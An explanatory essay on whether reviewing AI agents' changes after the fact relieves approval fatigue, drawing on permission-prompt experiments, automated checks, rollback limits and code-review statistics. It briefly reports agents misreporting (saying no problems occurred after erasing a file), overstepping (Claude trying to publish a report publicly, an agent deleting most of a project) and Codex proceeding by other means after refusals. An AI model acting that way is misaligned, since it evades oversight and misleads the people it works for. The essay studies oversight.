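# Does reviewing an AI agent's changes afterwards solve approval fatigue or only move it?

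## What does review after the fact replace, and what would count as oversight?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command shell (a text window for running programs), a web browser or a database. A chatbot leaves the user to act on its answer, but an agent edits the files, runs the commands and fills in the web forms itself, so its mistakes take effect unless something stops them. For a time the usual safeguard was the approval prompt, which halts the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. Many products now drop most of these prompts and let the agent act first. A person inspects the work later (post-hoc review), often with some way to undo it.

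Reviewing changes afterwards is one of several ways to supervise an agent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 on how they handle permissions. Some set limits in advance, some watch the agent as it runs, and some review the result at the end. How closely they check depends on how important the task is, how much they trust the agent and how much time they have. Products that let the agent act first rely mostly on the review at the end.

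### The same task under three arrangements

Suppose an online shop is retiring its old "basic" subscription. An employee asks an agent to move its customers to a new plan in the customer database, edit the billing code to charge the new price, and email those customers about the change. The agent writes a database command that selects everyone whose plan is "basic" but fails to exclude people who have cancelled, so 600 former customers return to the list of paying ones. The agent then takes the email addresses from the same list. Nothing crashes and no error appears.

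Under approval of each action, the agent stops before the database command, before each edit to the code and before the email. The employee has almost complete control over the outcome, since one click prevents the action, but has poorer information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval prompts show commands and not what the commands will do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that a conventional prompt describes the pending action only in part, and leaves out both what the user originally allowed and how earlier steps bear on this one. In the shop's case, the email prompt may show a perfectly good letter, while the fault lies in a command that the employee approved twenty minutes earlier.

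Agents also send a great many approval prompts, which leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the AI company's coding agent, describes this as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, named this fatigue as a core vulnerability of asking for approval of every action.

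Review before release lets the agent finish the whole job where it cannot yet affect anyone. The agent may work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its commands can reach. It edits the code on a branch (a separate line of development), runs the database update on a copy and leaves the emails as drafts. It then opens a pull request for the code, which is a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the main version. Because this review happens before the merge, the reviewer can still reject the changes. An employee who spots the cancelled accounts can refuse the whole batch before any customer is affected. The pull request covers only the code, though. Unless somebody has also arranged for the agent to use a database copy and email drafts, it may already have updated the live database and sent the emails by the time it opens the pull request.

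Review after release has no such holding place. The agent updates the real database, puts the new code into service and sends the letters, and the employee reads about it that afternoon. An audit can then lead to repairs, but it is too late to refuse the changes.

| | Approval of each action | Review before release | Review after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee judges | One command or edit at a time | Finished work, not yet in effect | Finished work, already in effect |
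| Faulty database update | A refusal prevents it | A refusal discards the copy | The employee restores the old records, if a saved version exists |
| Faulty billing code | A refusal prevents the edit | A refusal keeps it out of the main version | The employee reverts it, perhaps after some wrong charges |
| Email to former customers | A refusal prevents it | The employee deletes the drafts | The employee can send a correction |

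### What the reviewer reads and what undo restores

Reviewers of finished work mostly read three kinds of material. A diff shows the lines a change added, removed or altered. An audit log records the actions an agent or user took, with times and accounts. A change summary is a short description in ordinary language, often written by the agent. The missing condition in the shop's command can be hard to see in any of them. The diff of the billing code will not contain it, because the fault is in the database command. The log will contain it, but the reader has to piece the steps together, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* observes of chronological logs. The summary may state, truthfully, that the agent migrated all customers on the basic plan.

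A checkpoint is a saved state, and rollback is the act of returning to it. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, creates a checkpoint before every instruction the user types, but these checkpoints do not cover files that the agent changed through shell commands. Some writers, as in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), also use "rollback" to include compensation, meaning new actions that offset effects already in the world. It is better to keep the two terms separate, because compensation does not restore the earlier state. Examples of compensation include a refund and, in *Task-State Governance* (2026), a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification.

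*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The shop's database meets these requirements if there was a backup, the employee has the right to restore it, and no charge has gone out to a former customer. The code meets them on similar terms. The email fails once somebody receives it, even if there are good backups. Waghmare and Sufi note that an audit log may meet only the recording requirement, so a complete log does not guarantee the ability to undo.

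### Acting first as the default

Anthropic's default settings show how ordinary this way of working has become. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start without routine prompts from 14 August. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the switch on the day. An update of 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on the same plans, starting the following week. Claude Code's documentation now lists it as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. The apps are also used for work unrelated to programming. *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's guide to its agent for office tasks, invites users to describe an outcome, step away and come back to finished work.

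An automated check and later human review have together replaced the approval prompt. A second model reviews many of the agent's actions before they run and blocks those it classes as risky. The person then receives the finished work. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, told Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, that an agent he started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m. and gave him three pull requests in the morning.

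Edits to files inside the project generally skip the check because, according to Anthropic's engineering post, people can review them through version control, the system that stores every past version of the code. Later review is therefore the only review those edits get. Humans keep a veto over some other actions. Anthropic's documentation says the check blocks production database migrations by default, along with merging a pull request that no human has approved. But it also lists pushing code straight to the repository's main branch as allowed, although the earlier engineering post named this among the things to block. Whether a team reviews code before or after release can therefore depend on whether its repository is set to refuse direct pushes.

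Some users don't rely on later review for actions it could not undo. A platform engineering manager whom Vorwerck interviewed told the system not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people, and another engineer goes back to checking each step when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* similarly advises users of browser agents to stay close, or return to manual approval, when a task involves money or messages sent in their name.

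### Three conditions for oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The presence of a reviewer does not settle whether any of this happens. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is little more than a formality unless reviewers have evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, the standing to step in and some way to alter what happens. Applied to an agent's changes, this comes down to three conditions:

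1. The reviewer notices the mistake.
2. The reviewer notices it in time.
3. The reviewer can still do something about it.

An approval prompt comes before the action, so the reviewer still has time to stop it and nothing has to be undone. It fails only when the reviewer doesn't notice a problem. Review before release has the same advantage as long as the work really is contained. Review after release doesn't guarantee that there will still be time to act or that the harm can be undone, so it makes sense only if people notice much more when they look at a result than when they look at a command.

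People may well judge an agent's changes better afterwards than one prompt at a time. A diff of the whole change shows how the parts fit, and a list of affected customers is easier to judge than a line of database code. Some programmers already consider the prompts wasted effort for this reason. In *The "accept changes" stuff feels redundant with reviewing git diffs*, a post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a developer who reads the accumulated changes before committing them anyway wants to switch the prompts off.

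By contrast, Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that people must assess an agent's conduct while it runs, because AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that reviewing outputs does not detect. Their argument applies most strongly to reviewers who see only the end product. A full log gives reviewers more to go on, but someone has to read it, so oversight still depends on the reader's attention.

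### What "merely relocates" would mean

Testing whether post-hoc review only moves the fatigue requires a detection rate (the share of faulty or harmful changes that a reviewer notices) and a baseline to compare it with. Anthropic provides a baseline for prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one planted dangerous command, 13.6% refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The company was arguing for its own replacement for prompts, and the testers worked in a staged environment with none of their own code at risk. The decline with volume is therefore more useful than the exact level, which may not carry over to other settings.

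After a person has gone through a volume *v* of agent work, their detection rate is *p(v)* at the approval prompt and *r(v)* in post-hoc review. Review only moves the fatigue if *r(v)* is no higher than *p(v)* and falls in the same way as *v* grows. Reviewers might instead start well above the prompt rate but fall just as fast, so the gain would last only while the queue is short. Or their rate might stay level but poor, which would be a failure of oversight that fatigue doesn't explain.

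Volume has to be measured by the amount of agent work rather than the number of decisions, because three pull requests in the morning may contain several hundred actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a finite budget and compares two hypothetical safeguards. A reviewer who is asked for approval five times reads each request with care, while one who is asked three hundred times approves a malicious action. This thought experiment supports asking less often, but it supports post-hoc review only if reviewers take as much care over each decision when it covers sixty times as much work.

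A fair test also counts false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. It needs known faults too, whether planted or confirmed later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can review, and warns that it can go unnoticed long before any particular failure. A month without incidents is therefore very little evidence of how well a team's reviewers are doing.

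Even a better detection rate may not be enough after release, because a mistake must be noticed, noticed in time, and repairable. In an invented example, reviewers notice 40% of mistakes, half of those in time, and can repair 80% of the ones they notice in time. They therefore fix 16% of all mistakes (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8), hardly more than the testers stopped at the prompt, although the reviewers noticed about three times as many as the testers did.

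Evidence that review after the fact does more than move approval fatigue would have to show that reviewers of finished work notice clearly more of the same kinds of fault than people at prompts do, or that they keep noticing faults at the same rate as the workload rises. If the work has already been released, they would also have to notice the faults while there is still time for a remedy. A fall in total harm would not show this by itself, since the automated check may have caused it, and neither would higher output. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted the new mode ship about 25% more pull requests, and if people are to review those, they will have about 25% more to read.

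## Why do people stop reading approval prompts, and are results easier to judge?

The main measurement of how people handle dangerous approval prompts comes from an experiment with 1,053 testers that Anthropic published in its August announcement. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

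The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only about 5% of the 116 commands that the check let through. The numbers are small, but they bear on post-hoc review because someone who inspects the agent's work later sees the effects of only the commands the check allowed. Any bad commands among them may also be harder than average for a person to spot.

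The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one such command, so these figures compare different groups of testers rather than tracking the same person through a session. Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when each tester would meet the command, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the fall.

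Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the staged setting probably made the testers less careful. Of the practitioners who responded to Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how much of the 13.6% came from testers recognizing danger and how much from a general readiness to refuse.

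The planted commands may also have been easier for the check to catch than real ones. In Anthropic's test of an earlier version, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and the company warned against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The day after the August announcement, the programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that constant requests for confirmation don't make people behave safely, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

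In a separate experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues also report that people explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, using approval of each action, automated review or rules they had written themselves. Anthropic's data from real use are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

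### Repetition

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* attributes it to nerve cells responding less to a repeated stimulus, and notes that users who keep seeing security warnings may take fewer precautions. In an experiment described in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of the field, the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. People can also tune out a warning they have never seen if it resembles familiar notifications, according to *When information security depends on font size*. That could help explain Anthropic's result, since the dangerous command replaced an ordinary one in a long run of prompts.

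Users are only partly aware that they become less careful with permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, while 47.7% believed they read requests carefully.

Habituation is not total, however. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports experiments in which anti-fraud warnings made people take longer over mobile payments, especially when the risk was moderate. A well-designed warning can apparently still make people stop and think, though this doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

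Repetition also affects post-hoc review, though probably less strongly. Many prompts are nearly identical, whereas two diffs rarely contain the same lines, but reviewers still have the repeated experience of finding nothing wrong. Salerno and colleagues found that 31.8% of the practitioners they surveyed oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable, and 42.1% sometimes skim or skip its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. They also cite evidence that pull requests written with AI receive fewer recorded comments and reviews than those written by people alone.

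### Rarity of real danger

Most of an agent's requests are harmless, so a person who reads them all spends nearly all that effort confirming that nothing is wrong. Psychologists have studied the same problem in visual search, with airport baggage and medical scans in mind. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for tools in images cluttered with other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

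Some kinds of target can be even rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches from a luggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

People might miss rare targets because they can't tell them from harmless cases, or because they become less willing to report them. Signal detection theory separates these explanations using *H*, the share of real targets a person reports, and *F*, the share of harmless cases they report by mistake. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve.

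- Sensitivity is *d′* = *z(H)* − *z(F)*, and measures how well the person tells targets from harmless cases.
- The criterion is *c* = −½[*z(H)* + *z(F)*], and a higher value means that the person wants more evidence before reporting a target.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) showed no reliable change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the figure. The effect did not differ reliably between novices and professionals.

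The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people expect even more strongly to find nothing. A user who approves a hundred commands and sees no harm may likewise come to expect that the next one is safe.

Other experiments suggest different mechanisms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people had often seen the target but answered too quickly, and that they caught these mistakes when they could correct their last response. By analogy, a brief chance to undo would help a user who realises the error while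 clicking, but not one who never read the command. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn and notes that it affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

All these experiments used pictures, whereas an approval prompt is a short text that somebody has to interpret. The effect's direction is therefore more likely to carry over than its size.

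A post-hoc review is more likely to involve a fault than a single approval prompt because it covers many actions. Suppose one agent action in a thousand is faulty, independently of the others. A prompt for one action then involves a fault 0.1% of the time, while a review of 100 actions involves at least one fault about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The reviewer has much more reason to expect a problem, but also has a hundred actions to search.

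Some faults remain rare even when changes are bundled. A reviewer may correct a clumsy function every day but see a leaked password only once a year, and the luggage game suggests that people look less hard for things that rarely turn up. An automated check that blocks most dangerous commands makes the remaining ones even rarer, and so harder for the later reviewer to catch.

### Missing context

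Some prompts don't contain enough information for even an attentive person to judge them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in current products show a raw command on one line. This is the least informative format the survey describes, and the most informative are previews of diffs and abstract plans.

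The earlier request to run setup.py is an example. People have little reason to keep reading prompts if they gain nothing from them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of file damage and leaks, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them and automatic approval of everything contributed to 80.

Changes are easier to judge in a later review because their effects exist by then and a tool can list the files that changed. This advantage is smaller when the diff leaves something out or the reviewer hasn't followed the work. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that it is hard to understand what an agent did from the final result alone. Research cited by *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers struggled to review unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

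Reviewers may not learn about a problem from the agent's own account. Among the file reports that recorded how the agent reacted, 68% describe it as continuing as if nothing had gone wrong. Right after erasing a file, one agent said that no problems had occurred.

### Interruption and the cost of refusing

Approval prompts interrupt other work, and Anthropic estimates that they require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses prompts.

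Post-hoc review largely removes this cause, since people can choose when to look, but it doesn't give them more time. An interviewee with three hours to deliver told Salerno and colleagues that he or she would read nothing, test whether the result worked and ship it. Experienced users may be finding their own compromise. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, they turn on automatic approval more often than newer users but also interrupt the agent more often, which is closer to watching it work than to reviewing it afterwards.

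Refusing a request is also more trouble than approving it. Approval takes one click, and usually nothing bad follows. A refusal may stop the task or make the agent try another way. After one practitioner refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it eventually stopped asking for approval and carried on by other means. People may turn off a safeguard that keeps blocking their work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a Cursor user who disabled delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

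A refusal can waste more work in post-hoc review. Rejecting a command may set the agent back a minute, but rejecting a pull request that it worked on all night discards the good parts with the bad, unless the reviewer can separate them. By then the reviewer is also looking at something that seems to work. Asking for one correction wastes less, but the reviewer must first find what needs correcting.

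### The argument for judging outcomes

In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the most direct case for reviewing afterwards. They call checking an action before it runs "pre-facto validation" and checking its outcome "post-facto validation". Pre-facto validation requires people to predict what code or a command will do. Code is notoriously hard to understand, so it is often easier to look at what happened.

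Letting actions run unchecked is risky, so Patil and colleagues' argument depends on two safeguards, undo and what they call damage confinement. Users should be able to undo an action wherever possible. Where they can't, damage confinement must limit the worst that can happen. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account.

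For a database, their system, GoEx, can hold the agent's changes in an open transaction until the user commits them, which amounts to review before release. It can also make the changes immediately and rely on a language model to write an operation that reverses them. GoEx first tests both the changes and the reverse operation on a small mock database. This approach scales better, but the reverse operation may not behave as expected. For actions such as sending a message, GoEx limits which accounts the agent can reach. A request that mentions Slack, a workplace messaging service, gives the agent access to the user's Slack credentials but not their bank credentials. That limit wouldn't stop the agent from posting a confidential message in the wrong Slack channel.

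The argument addresses two of the causes of fatigue well, because outcomes supply some of the context that commands lack and people can inspect them without stopping the agent. But Patil and colleagues offer a system design and reasoning, and no experiment comparing how many errors people catch in outcomes and in proposed actions. They also accept that the process may matter more than the outcome in some work, such as producing an audit report, and warn that feedback on an agent's actions can arrive late, when other work may already depend on a mistake.

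### A broken page, a security flaw and a leaked file

Suppose an agent edits a website's styling rules, and the menu ends up covering the text. Few people could predict this from the edited line, but anyone who opens the page will see it. If the agent worked on a private preview, no visitor was affected, and restoring the old file fixes the problem. Reviewing the result afterwards is clearly better here than approving the edit beforehand, at least if the reviewer opens the page on a phone as well as a laptop.

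Many real accidents may be this visible. In the file reports that recorded when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, about 10% noticed later and about 8% remained unaware. These figures probably overstate how often people notice, because someone who never discovers a loss doesn't report it. Security researchers reported the cases in which users remained unaware, and these typically involved the theft of login details.

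Now suppose the agent adds a search box that inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. The box returns the right results for every ordinary search, but an attacker can type text that the database treats as an instruction and use it to read customers' records. The reviewer can't find this flaw by checking ordinary results. They have to read the code or test it with hostile input, so they lose the advantage that Patil and colleagues claim for results. Confidence is also a poor guide. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure.

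A leaked file poses a different problem, because the mistake may be easy to recognise but hard to undo. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt. If it had gone through, a reviewer could have recognised the mistake at once from the public address in the log, but deleting the page wouldn't have undone the disclosure to anyone who had already read it. A prompt is the better safeguard here, provided that it shows the destination clearly and the user reads it.

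*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* combines approval prompts with later review. Its experimental file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes for review at the end, but prompts the user for approval before the agent reads a sensitive file. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tests with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agents left them for the user to catch.

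### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 3%, according to Anthropic's August announcement. The company's earlier engineering post put the approval rate at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The size and form of the decision may explain much of this. A plan covers a whole task and describes it in terms close to the user's own goal, so a mistake is easier to recognise in a plan than in an isolated command. A task may involve hundreds of commands but only one plan, so users are less likely to start approving plans out of habit. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

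But users judge a plan before the agent acts, so the 39% figure supports asking about larger units of work, not asking afterwards. A finished change may cover as much as a plan, but it is usually much longer, and rejecting it wastes work. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when a single early error can force them to start again. Their preference may differ from what helps them catch mistakes.

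Rejection rates don't prove that people read plans carefully, either. If a share *π* of requests deserves refusal, and *H* and *F* are the rates at which a person refuses bad and good requests, the overall rejection rate is

*R* = *πH* + (1 − *π*)*F*.

If 3% of permission requests are bad, a perfect reader and someone who rejects 3% at random would both approve 97% of requests on average. The 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with either excellent oversight or none. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence because every planted command was dangerous, so *H* can be measured directly.

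The 39% figure is ambiguous in the same way. Plans may need changing more often than commands do, and a user may reject one to add a detail or because the task has changed. Someone could send back four plans in ten over matters of taste and still overlook a step that deletes a backup. Little is known about whether people who are careful with one kind of decision are also careful with another. Researchers have mostly studied code review and permission prompts separately, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out, although coding agents now show the same developer both within a single task.

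## How closely do people read large changes made by agents?

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month and put no limit on how much engineers could use AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-authored work.

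Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each person's output before and after adoption, then subtract the change among other developers at the company whose use of AI stayed the same. This supports their claim that AI raised output. The review figures, however, are monthly totals for the whole company, so they show how review changed as the work grew but can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that happened there. They count only reviews by people other than the author and exclude bots, which produced about 38% of the review records.

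From early 2025 to April 2026, pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and silent approvals stayed at roughly half. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Total commenting rose, although these percentages don't show it. The table below applies the percentages to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

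| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before. But the number of changes without a human comment grew fourfold, from 61 to 245, and the number that no second person reviewed grew ninefold.

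The calculation assumes that the percentages and the volume start from the same months, which is uncertain. The 3.1-fold growth is measured against January to April 2025, but He and colleagues don't say which month the 89% and 39% come from. They also report that the share of merged pull requests with comments peaked at about 48% before the June 2025 goal. Starting from 48% would not change the direction of the result, but the number of changes with a comment would have risen by only about a third, and the number without one would have grown nearly five times.

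The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. As far as comments can show, people at this company did about as much careful reviewing as before. They approved most of the extra work without comment or let it through without reviewing it.

The company's records show that a second person looked at the code less often. Because the company deploys its changes automatically, that person had the last chance to refuse them. Someone may still have read the changes that were approved without comment or never reviewed. A short, correct change may need no comment, and the developer who gave the agent its task may have read every line before opening the pull request. That is also post-hoc review, but the records can't show how often it happened.

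### Reverts and later fixes stayed flat

He and colleagues also found evidence that thinner review did little harm. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. After the company set its goal, the size-adjusted revert rate was 6.7 percentage points lower for AI-authored changes than for other changes by the same author in the same month.

AI-authored changes also didn't seem to need more repair. In the week after such a change, its author opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But these authors also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, which faulty code wouldn't explain. They were apparently busier in general, and the difference between the two figures was too small to distinguish from chance.

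Among merged changes that received a review, those written by AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They did not go through more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret the extra comments as a sign of more engagement.

These comparisons set AI-authored changes beside other changes from the same month, so they would not detect reviewers becoming less careful with everything. The 20% also refers to elapsed time, which includes nights, meetings and other people's pull requests, so a change can wait three days and get only ten minutes of attention.

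Reverts are a weak measure of missed faults because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it. Leaving aside reverts made for other reasons, the revert rate is roughly

*d* × (1 − *r*) × *s* × *b*,

where *d* is the share of changes with a fault, *r* is the share of those faults caught before the merge, *s* is the share of missed faults that somebody notices during the study, and *b* is the share of noticed faults that the team handles by reverting the change instead of writing a fix.

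Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a fault, and reviewers go from catching 4 of them to catching 2. The number they miss rises from 6 to 8. But fewer people have read the code, so the share of missed faults that anyone later notices falls from 40% to 30%. The team notices 2.4 faults per 100 changes in both periods, and the revert rate stays the same. These numbers are invented, but less attentive review can both let more faults through and keep them out of the statistics. The security flaw in the search box, for example, could go unnoticed for years.

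Counting follow-up fixes helps a little because it includes faults that the team repaired without reverting the change. But developers opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of all changes, so most of these fixes were probably unrelated to the preceding change. The measure also misses repairs made by another person or after two weeks. He et al. call the result suggestive and treat the steady revert rate only as evidence against an acute collapse in quality.

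Alternatively, the automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for, in which case quality did hold. The company's records can't show whether this happened without a count of all the faults in the changes.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) gets closer to such a count. It compares how often bugs were introduced by 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people in popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is reassuring about the code that agents wrote in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about review, because agents mostly worked on repetitive, well-defined tasks and the study didn't compare changes that people read closely with changes they didn't.

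### Reviews of agents' work in open-source projects

Open-source code reviews are usually public, so researchers can check whether one company's experience is typical. The results vary a good deal depending on what the researchers count.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% received no review. Of the rest, AI systems alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. People therefore reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests.

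Much of this lack of review reflects the projects where agents were working, rather than neglect of agents in particular. Duma and colleagues looked at projects that had both agent and human pull requests in their data. In those projects, 71% of the agents' pull requests received some review, compared with 65% of the human ones. Their figures imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. In the remaining projects, about 74% of the agents' pull requests had no review.

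Agents' and humans' pull requests differed more in what people wrote on them than in how often people took part. In the shared projects, 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Someone giving such an instruction may have read the change carefully or may only be passing on an error message. Even the remaining comments, which Duma and colleagues class as human review, include remarks like "thanks" and "done".

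Projects may also have become stricter with time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a sample of public projects and found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, where the share for human pull requests had held steady. If the same is true of projects generally, an alarming figure from 2025 may describe a passing phase.

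How often agents' work receives independent review, however, depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, whereas 21.5% of human pull requests had no more independent review than that. Agents' work receives independent review more often than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author checking their own work. Both choices are defensible. The first is closer to the truth for a user working alone, since nobody else will review the work, while the second is the one that matters for a team that relies on a second reviewer.

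*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question researchers about the AI-written work they approve. The paper treats how often people review changes separately from how closely they read them. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026, across 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. In the later period, reviewers looked at about 80% of merged pull requests without detectable AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but a few busy repositories account for most of that gap, and it disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of contributors instead of pull requests.

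Comments from human reviewers fell much more, from about 4 per thousand lines in early 2024 to less than half that by June 2026. Reviewers then left 1.8 on changes without detectable AI use and 1.4 on changes with it. The two groups may be less distinct than they look, because many AI tools leave no trace and some of the apparently human code was surely written by AI.

Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts produced 4.7% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of their work that received a human review fell from around half to 20% in June 2026, and only 3 to 7% of their work received a comment on a specific line. These accounts are the closest match in the open-source data to an engineer who starts a fleet of agents in the evening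 and merges the results in the morning.

But Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone and did not check what the accounts submitted or whether AI wrote it. Some may post routine version updates that need little reading. The decline also comes largely from a change in the mix of repositories. Among repositories that were active throughout, reviewers still looked at about 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, not far below the early 2024 level.
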